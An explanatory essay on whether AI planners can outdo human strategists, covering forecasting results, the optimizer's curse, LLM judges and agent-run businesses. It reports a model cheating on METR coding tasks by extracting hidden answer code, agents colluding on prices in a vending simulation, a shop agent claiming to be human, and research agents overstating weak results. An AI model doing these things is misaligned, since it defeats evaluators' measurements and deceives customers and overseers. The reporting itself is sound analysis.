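In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that trained people are already close to the limit of how accurately political events can be forecast. They think machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, which rarely matters in other tasks. They don't say how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

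*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, lists this prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. The 2026 results don't falsify it yet. Machines now forecast about as well as the best people, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if both were near the lowest possible error. The contests also cover oil prices and other subjects as well as political events. In Wang and colleagues' test, search brought little or no improvement on geopolitical questions.

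But equal scores don't show that anyone has reached the lowest possible error, and one result suggests that people haven't. Alur and colleagues' system made 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology for events with active prediction markets. The system scored 0.126, the market price scored 0.111, and a mixture with about one third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106 (lower is better). If the market price had already been as accurate as possible, mixing in a less accurate forecast couldn't have improved it.

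The improvement was small, and it wasn't measured on political questions alone. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong if AI scores keep improving and beat the new panel's by a wide margin on political questions.

### Does the advantage shrink over time?

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that greater intelligence helps less as the planning horizon lengthens, because in a chaotic world extra calculation about the distant future soon goes into details that chance will change. A machine might be far better than people at a week's programming but only slightly better at choosing a five-year strategy. If so, human leaders with good short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own.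 They consider these claims more likely true than false, but not proven.

Studies show that skill can still help people forecast events most of a year ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Ye and colleagues' results fit Barak and Edelman's argument better. Market prices were more accurate than the AI agents throughout, but the difference in Brier score grew from 0.073 in the first third of an event's life to 0.168 in the last third. The better forecaster had a smaller advantage when the outcome was further away. But these events all opened and closed within three months, and the scores allow for several possible outcomes, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores.

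Nobody has tested AI forecasters over several years, because good ones haven't existed that long. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge on that timescale. Base rates may also mislead when a field changes quickly. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this forecast among a series of underestimates of AI progress by both people and machines.

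A planner may not need to see five years ahead if it can revise its plan every quarter. If slightly better decisions let one firm grow 2% more than its rival each quarter, it will gain 49% on the rival over 20 quarters (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). Strong chess players win in a similar way, without seeing the end of the game from the opening. But Barak and Edelman's argument implies that the rival's managers could cancel much of that advantage by using AI for their own quarterly decisions.

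### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know facts about particular times and places. A warehouse manager may know that her drivers hate a rival brand's seats, and a mechanic may know which spare part always arrives late. Neither has any reason to publish this, so a planner could read every document in the country without finding it.

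Hayek was writing about why central planners can't replace markets, which use such knowledge without collecting it. Buyers and sellers act on what they know, and their actions move prices. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes prediction markets the same way. This may be one reason market prices were hard to beat in Ye and colleagues' test, where the agents could search only a news archive.

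The reply to Hayek is that a planner can buy some of this information. The forklift maker could pay 100 warehouse managers $500 each, or $50,000 in total, to try its machine for a day. If 60 said they would switch, the share of all managers who would switch is probably between about 50% and 70%, provided the 100 were typical and meant what they said. The maker could also offer the forklifts at different prices in different ports and see how many it sold at each price.

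That is cheap compared with a $200 million budget, and an AI system could design many such experiments and hire people to run them. But human firms can do this too, so the AI has an advantage only if it chooses better experiments or learns more from them. Experiments also take time and may warn the rival. The AI still cannot observe the directors' private intentions, and some directors may not yet know what they would do.

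### Forecasting events and forecasting the effects of an action

Most contest questions ask what will happen, but a planner needs to know what its own action would cause. A forecaster can predict tomorrow's rain without affecting it, but the rival's prices depend partly on whether the forklift maker builds a factory.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes three kinds of forecast. A plain forecast gives the chance that the rival will cut its prices. A conditional forecast gives the chance of a price cut in the cases where the firm builds. A causal forecast compares what the same rival would do if the firm built and if it didn't.

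Conditional and causal forecasts differ when the same circumstances influence both the action and the outcome. Suppose 100 earlier entrants tended to build factories where the local rival was weak (the figures are invented):

| | Price cuts after building | Price cuts after buying a local firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak rival | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Strong rival | 6 of 10 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
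| All cases | 14 of 50 (28%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

In the totals, building appears to provoke fewer price cuts than buying. But when weak and strong rivals are considered separately, building provokes more price cuts in both groups. A system that reported the totals could make accurate conditional forecasts about similar entrants and still give this firm bad advice.

An AI can compare many more combinations of circumstances than people have time to. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, and a system could make a forecast for each. Comparing them corrects the bias only if the ten factors include the important ones. If earlier entrants chose to build because of private knowledge about their rivals, that knowledge won't be in the public record, however much of it the system searches.

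Experiments avoid this problem when the firm can assign actions at random. If it tosses a coin to decide which ports get a lower price, demand in each port can't influence the choice. A firm can do this with 20 ports but not with a single factory.

Good results in ordinary forecasting contests may not carry over to conditional or causal forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found in an earlier test that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to measure causal forecasting. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare a causal forecast with the range of results.

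## Who or what can tell a good plan from a bad one?

A Go program can finish a simulated game and count the territory. A proof checker can verify each line of a proof, and a test suite can show within minutes that a change has broken a program. These checks are reliable and take little computation, so a planner can repeat them millions of times. The forklift maker has to wait five years for its result and gets only one. Even then, its directors may disagree about what the result means. If the firm has lost money, one can blame the plan, another the sales team and a third a recession that nobody expected.

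The planner needs an evaluator that can score plans before anyone knows how they turn out, and it gets very little feedback for correcting that evaluator.

### How much can results teach?

Suppose the usual way of choosing strategies succeeds half the time and a new way succeeds with probability p. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. By those standards, the number of independent trials they need is about

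n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| Success rate of the new way | Trials needed to distinguish it from 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

A firm that tried 780 five-year plans one after another would need 3,900 years. If it didn't already know that the usual way of planning succeeds half the time, it would have to test both the usual way and the alternative, with about 1,560 trials of each.

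A single result is very weak evidence of a planner's skill. If the board thinks a planner's success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 55%, one success raises the probability that it is 55% from 50% to only 52.4%.

Smaller decisions, such as prices in different ports, give more feedback, but early results can mislead. The lack of feedback makes it hard to know whether a machine or a human board is the better strategist, and it is no reason to favor the board, which lacks feedback too.

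### The optimizer's curse

Without results, the planner has to choose by its estimates, and the plan with the highest estimate is usually overestimated. Model exploitation is one case of this. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the overestimation occurs even when the estimates are right on average.

The effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. If the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan appears better than it is by the following amounts on average:

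| Plans compared | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error | Overestimate if the standard deviation is $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | $17 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | $31 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | $50 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $65 million |

Comparing 1,000 plans instead of 10 adds $34 million to the forecast and nothing to the profit.

The overestimate shrinks as the plans' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original figures, calculated it for three plans with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring plans are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07, and the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time.

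Wider search can also find better plans. Suppose the true values of possible plans and the evaluator's errors each have a standard deviation of $20 million. The best-looking of 10 plans appears to beat the average plan by $44 million and actually beats it by $22 million. With 1,000 plans, those figures are $92 million and $46 million. The wider search therefore finds a plan worth $24 million more, though half of that plan's apparent advantage over the average comes from evaluator error.

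Recursive decomposition adds these overestimates together. If a planner splits a problem into four parts and picks the best-looking of ten equally good options for each, with a typical error of $5 million per option, its combined plan will look about $31 million better than it is.

People have the same problem in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize most. Economists call this the winner's curse. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, a 1983 experiment, found that overbidding became more likely when the prize's value was more uncertain or more people were bidding.

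### How to correct for it

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. If similar plans have an average value m and a standard deviation s, and the evaluator's error has a standard deviation e, the corrected value is

m + [ s² / (s² + e²) ] × (estimate − m)

The less reliable the estimate, the closer this formula pulls it to the average. Suppose earlier market entries earned $30 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The planner values buying the local manufacturer at $55 million, with a typical error of $10 million. It values an untried leasing scheme at $80 million, with a typical error of $40 million. The corrected values are $50 million for buying and $40 million for leasing, so the correction reverses the ranking. If both estimates had been equally reliable, the correction would have lowered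 both values without changing the ranking.

Finding m and s is the hard part, as several readers objected in response to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the method. One pointed out that the correction depends on further estimates and might hide old mistakes. Another suggested trying harder to disprove the options that look best, and penalizing whatever uncertainty remains. That seems sensible for a planner with spare computing power.

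A company that runs many experiments can estimate the averages from its own records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe such a correction at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. It adjusts each result according to the features of that experiment, and they report that it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. The forklift maker has too few comparable cases to estimate the averages this way.

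The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes finding the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is. The board must do the first to choose a plan and the second to decide how much to borrow for it.

### When a score becomes the goal

These corrections work for random errors, but a wide search can also find plans that score well because they exploit a difference between the score and the real goal.

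The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more generally: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The forklift planner can't observe five-year profits in advance, so it might score plans by their predicted first-year orders. Orders and profits normally go together, but a planner that searches for the most orders may find a plan that lets customers cancel free of charge, which would bring in many orders but very little profit.

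Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a loophole like this and always gets the top score. A search through ten plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance. A search through 10,000 almost certainly includes one. In this case, searching more makes the chosen plan worse. Pulling every score toward the average by the same proportion doesn't help, because the plan with the loophole still ranks first.

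Loopholes cause trouble even in software, where checks are unusually good. The research non-profit METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

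| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

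METR could at least compare the model's behavior with the rules of each task, but strategy has no such rules. If a planner recommends signing customers to contracts they don't fully understand, some directors may call that a loophole and others good salesmanship.

### Can language models judge plans?

A firm could ask a language model to score its plans. AI developers already use such judges widely, because they are much cheaper than experts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on about 541,000 judgments. Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

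κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The table compares two kinds of judgment.

| Judge | κ with experts' preferences between chatbot answers | κ when one answer is objectively right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

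Judging a strategic plan is more like the first kind of judgment, where nobody can look up the answer. The lower scores on that kind may partly reflect disagreement among the experts.

Judges look better when measured by raw agreement than by kappa. On the preference test, judges that matched the experts about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of the difference is probably because the raw figure excludes comparisons that the experts called ties.

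A judge can also be consistently wrong. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts as before, but the order of the answers strongly influenced both models. Qwen favored one position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

A judge's overall accuracy can overstate how well it chooses among several plans for the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

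The reason is that some questions get better answers than others, whoever answers them. GPT-5 could often tell which questions those were. This raised the correlation but didn't help it choose among four answers to the same question. Similarly, a judge of business plans might know that growing markets are better than shrinking ones, but that wouldn't help the forklift board choose among four plans for the same market.

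GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs of answers to a question. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same answers separately. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and direct comparison helped less reliably with four answers. Still, a planner would probably do better to compare its leading plans directly than to score each one separately.

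### Why more judges may not help

Adding judges helps little if they all make the same errors, as copies of a language model did when voting on steps of a puzzle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialized models that output only probabilities for permitted verdicts. On criteria with graded scales, the two kinds agreed with each other more than with people. Sending a specialized model's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

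*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in human-rights cases. Three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but the AI judges' shared view differed from the human one. A board that consulted all three AI judges might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

AI judges may be least reliable on machine-written plans, which are the ones that matter most here. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German legal problems, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human expert as judge when people had written the answers, but failed it completely when language models had. Fluent writing may hide weak reasoning from an AI judge, though the study doesn't establish this as the cause.

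Some evidence also favors the AI judges. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and five experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. It agreed with the majority of experts on 8 of 10 pairs, though ten pairs are too few to say much about its accuracy. The forecast could still hold with an imperfect judge if human judges of strategy are just as unreliable.

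### What war games can teach evaluators

War gamers have been settling disputed results for two centuries. In the 1820s, Prussian players used tables and dice to decide whether a cannon would stop a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgment instead, because the tables were too slow. War gamers still use both methods and mixtures of the two.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested whether the same choice matters for AI judges. Different judges ruled again on 378 actions from nine games about an AI security incident, using the same dice rolls. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled 10 on a 20-sided die. The rulebook turned the 60% into a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll for the strength of the argument, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

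Epstein then ran the same judges again to see how often they would contradict themselves.

| Judge | Outcomes changed when adjusting a target from the rules | Outcomes changed when setting the target freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Giving the judge more freedom affected outcomes more than replacing it with another company's model. The replacement changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than the judges' own inconsistency did. Fixed rules can also make different judges agree. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two AI judges using the same rubric agreed 96.3% of the time on whether responses followed the norms of research integrity.

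An average score can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the reversals canceled out. The panel also gave no useful warning of its mistakes. None of its members' 1,511 rulings expressed uncertainty, and the panel was no more likely to differ from the rulebook on actions where its members disagreed widely.

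Epstein's most useful suggestion for a planner is to count the rulings each conclusion depends on. In the games, a conclusion that depended on 190 rulings stayed the same under almost every change of judge, while one that depended on 15 changed whenever a judge ruled a second time. If the case for building the forklift factory depends on a single ruling about the rival's response, the board should examine that ruling before comparing hundreds of variations on the factory.

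He also recommends separating what a program can check from what needs judgment. A program can confirm that a plan stays within $200 million and doesn't promise more forklifts than the plant can make. If the judge's rating makes up only 15% of a simple total score, changing the judge can't move the score by more than that 15%, but it can still reverse the order of two plans with close scores.

Epstein's paper has not been peer reviewed, and he tested his own organization's game. The paper also measures only whether rulings are stable, and a rulebook can produce the same wrong ruling every time.

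### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

If checking a plan is much easier than making one, a firm could have a machine generate plans that no person would think of, and have people or simpler systems reject the bad ones. Checking is much easier for some problems, such as logic puzzles. A puzzle with 50 true-or-false variables has more than a quadrillion possible answers, but anyone can check a proposed answer by going through the conditions once.

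Rejecting a strategic plan can be just as easy. A plan that needs $230 million when the firm has $200 million will fail no matter what the rival does, and a critic needs to find only one such flaw to reject the plan.

Approving a plan is harder, because the checker has to consider everything the rival might do. There are far fewer sequences to examine once the firm's own moves are fixed, but the forklift example still has about 95 trillion. The checker can examine a sample of them, but it may miss the reply a clever rival would choose, and that reply may not be on the checker's list of possible moves.

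In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from another field where good work is hard to define. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

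The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Within ten hours, the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they then presented negative results as important findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

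The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized. But the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats rather than rethinking the research. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

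Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a gap between producing research and checking it. If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers could use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The agents also couldn't write a better paper just by knowing that one was weak.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though newer models may do better. Human checking is also unreliable. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

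This is somewhat reassuring for the forklift maker, because a critic that finds the fatal flaws in most bad plans would be valuable even if it couldn't identify the best one. But to outdo the best human groups, a planner has to choose well among plans with no obvious flaws, and judges have the most trouble with those choices.

### Who sets the goal?

Even an evaluator that knew every outcome couldn't rank the plans without a goal. In the first forklift example, building a factory was expected to earn $60 million, buying the local manufacturer $32 million and licensing the design $15.5 million. But building could also lose $80 million, and buying $10 million, while licensing would earn at least $5 million. A board that cares about the worst case could score each plan by

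expected profit + w × worst result

where w is the weight it gives to the worst case. Building scores highest if w is below 0.4, buying if it is between 0.4 and 1.1, and licensing if it is higher. More data could improve the profit estimates but couldn't determine w.

Directors with different values may also have no consistent view as a group. Suppose three directors rank the options as follows:

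| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Build | Buy | License |
| Director B | Buy | License | Build |
| Director C | License | Build | Buy |

In a group of three people, two can prefer building to buying, two buying to licensing, and two licensing to building. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always avoid this kind of problem while meeting a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person decide everything. If a group has no true ranking of its options, a more intelligent planner can't find one.

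Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can then determine the result. If the directors first choose between building and buying, and then compare the winner with licensing, they end up licensing. If they first compare buying with licensing, they end up building. The war-game specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work Epstein draws on, calls the umpire "the dominant player" for a similar reason. A planning system that drafts the options, scores them and decides which comparisons to show the board would have the same kind of influence, even if nobody intended it.

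The planner could instead show the directors which plan comes out best for each value of w and let them choose. That works for a board with three directors and one number to settle. A government planning a tax has to weigh growth against equality, and the interests of people alive now against those of people born later, and many of those affected have no say in the decision. Two planning teams could each have the better plan by their own side's values, and no test of planning skill could show which plan was better until somebody chose whose values to use.

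## How do AI planners do on business, military and government tasks?

Most tests of AI planners avoid disputes about values by using a goal that is easy to score, such as a shop's profit, a workable air mission or a win in a strategy game. Results so far are mixed. In a US Air Force experiment, the best software wrote plans much faster than military crews, and its plans were workable about twice as often. But AI agents running real shops have made basic mistakes, and agents playing Civilization VI lost most of their matches to the game's built-in opponents. None of these tests compared an AI system with the best human groups.

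### Advice for business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured the effect of AI advice on 640 small businesses in Kenya, in trades such as food, farming and car washing. From May to November 2023, a randomly chosen half of the owners could ask an adviser powered by GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp. 80% of the owners had never used such a system before, according to the team's article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

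The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Otis and colleagues report that owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect because small firms' profits vary so much. Subgroup results are also more likely than an overall result to be due to chance, so a second trial is needed to confirm the 15% gain.

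Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they picked different suggestions and carried them out differently. An adviser might tell a car wash owner to advertise, cut prices or offer waxing. Each is sensible for some car washes, but the owner has to know which one suits their street and customers.

The adviser only answered questions. It didn't simulate how each suggestion would affect a particular business, which might have shown the weaker owners what to avoid. The trial compared owners with the adviser to similar owners without it, so it can't show how GPT-4 would do against an experienced management team. Models have improved a lot since 2023, and a newer one might help more, but it might help the weaker owners less than expected if they still choose badly among its suggestions.

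In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared language models with entrepreneurs at writing strategies and with investors at judging them, and found the models roughly as good at both. They drew on a start-up competition and a start-up accelerator, which gives young companies money and training. They registered the experiment publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

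Matching entrepreneurs who are still looking for backing is well short of superhuman. The comparison was also based on opinions of written proposals, and a fluent proposal can score well and still fail. Nobody carried out an AI's plan and an entrepreneur's plan for the same company to see which earned more. The models wrote their strategies directly, without simulating the market.

A machine whose proposals were only as good as a founder's would still have an advantage, because it can write a hundred in the time the founder needs for one. But this helps little unless somebody can pick out the best one. GPT-5 was only slightly better than chance at picking the best of four answers when it scored each one separately.

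### Shops run by agents

An agent that runs a shop has to choose among its own ideas, and its bank balance shows how the choices turned out. The start-up Andon Labs built a simulation called Vending-Bench to test this. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

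Early models did poorly. According to *YC-Bench* (2026), a similar test in which agents run a simulated company for hundreds of turns, every model in the first Vending-Bench fell into loops of failure and rarely recovered. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

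Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, more than five times as much. The comparison is rough because no person actually earned the $63,000, and the estimate is for a vending machine that doesn't have two AI competitors nearby.

The contest is still one of the more relevant tests for strategy because the agents could respond to one another. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in most countries, so a firm that copied this strategy could be prosecuted. An agent's final balance doesn't show how much of it came from methods that a real board would have to reject.

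In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a Claude-based agent, Claudius, run a real shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office, selling merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Anthropic later switched to newer models, gave Claudius better business software and added a second agent as its manager. The shop then made money in most weeks. Anthropic credited the improvement more to the software and fixed procedures than to the manager, which was also too generous with customers.

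A similar vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters exploited the agent much as attackers exploited KataGo, but they did it through conversation alone.

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, with two human employees. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, so Luna needs sales to cover it. According to Slashdot's September summary of a visit by the news site SFGate, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

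One visit is weak evidence. Andon Labs also says it opened the shop to find out what agents can't do, rather than to make a profit. Axel Backlund, one of its founders, has said Luna can do each of the basic tasks of running a store but may lack some strategic element. If he is right, the agent can solve the subproblems and still fail to combine them into a shop that people want to visit.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, showed a similar mixture of competence and waste. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet service, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and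 on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. About a month after opening, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more positive about the same café in the same week. The café's early results are weak evidence for either view, because any new café pays for equipment before it has regular customers. The ordering mistakes are more informative than the loss. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed them on the agent's context window, because Mona lost track of what it had ordered once the record was no longer in the window. A written inventory could fix that, and better record-keeping helped Claudius.

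These businesses use a form of decomposition. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Human companies divide their work the same way, and doing so doesn't make an agent simulate the consequences of its decisions. Even a rough forecast of how many gloves a few baristas use in a month would have been a reason not to buy 3,000.

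The real shops show that agents could handle much of the routine work of opening a business in early 2026, but there is no sign yet that their judgment is better than people's. No human manager ran a matching shop with the same budget on the same street, so we can't tell from these shops whether agents are better or worse than an average shopkeeper.

### Air Force plans

The US Air Force has compared planning software directly with people in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force team build the tools, and military crews work on the same kind of problem with and without them.

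The second experiment, in 2025, covered a narrow task, choosing the best available weapon for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews without it. It was about as accurate as those crews after only two weeks of development.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, although the Air Force said that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of a commander's 300 options would be invalid. Unless a program can remove those automatically, having more options adds work for the person who has to choose.

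The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the strongest result for AI planners on a realistic task. Crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and AI tools from seven teams drew up courses of action, the military's term for sequences of steps meant to achieve a commander's aim. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting ship.

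People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the tools were "up to 90% faster", which would mean they took about two minutes.

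The difference in quality is harder to interpret. The Air Force ran the experiment and judged the plans itself, without seeing how they would have turned out in battle. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and the best score in a group is usually due partly to luck. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages.

The organizers also deliberately put the human crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). One participant was a fairly junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data.

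People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with details such as each missile's chance of defeating a given target. People often forgot or misremembered these details under pressure, while the best tools kept all of them. But the company behind the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its software could use. A human team with a well-organized database and a day to prepare might have done much better.

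Much of the improvement in quality therefore probably came from better recall under time pressure. Better recall is a military advantage, since wars also overload people with unfamiliar information, but judging what an enemy will do over several months is a different skill. The forklift maker's directors have weeks to look up anything they forget, so a machine that remembers every page would help them less.

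Engineers supplied the decomposition. The Air Force divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, and writing courses of action is only one of them. The tools accounted for fuel, risk, timing and routes, which requires some prediction of what each action would do. The experiment doesn't show that the tools simulated an intelligent enemy's replies. Human operators had to add the effects of weather by hand because of limits in the simulation.

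Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. A larger experiment followed in May 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as saying early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes another round that ended in September. It put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and measured the crew's workload. Edwards gives no new figures for speed or the share of workable plans.

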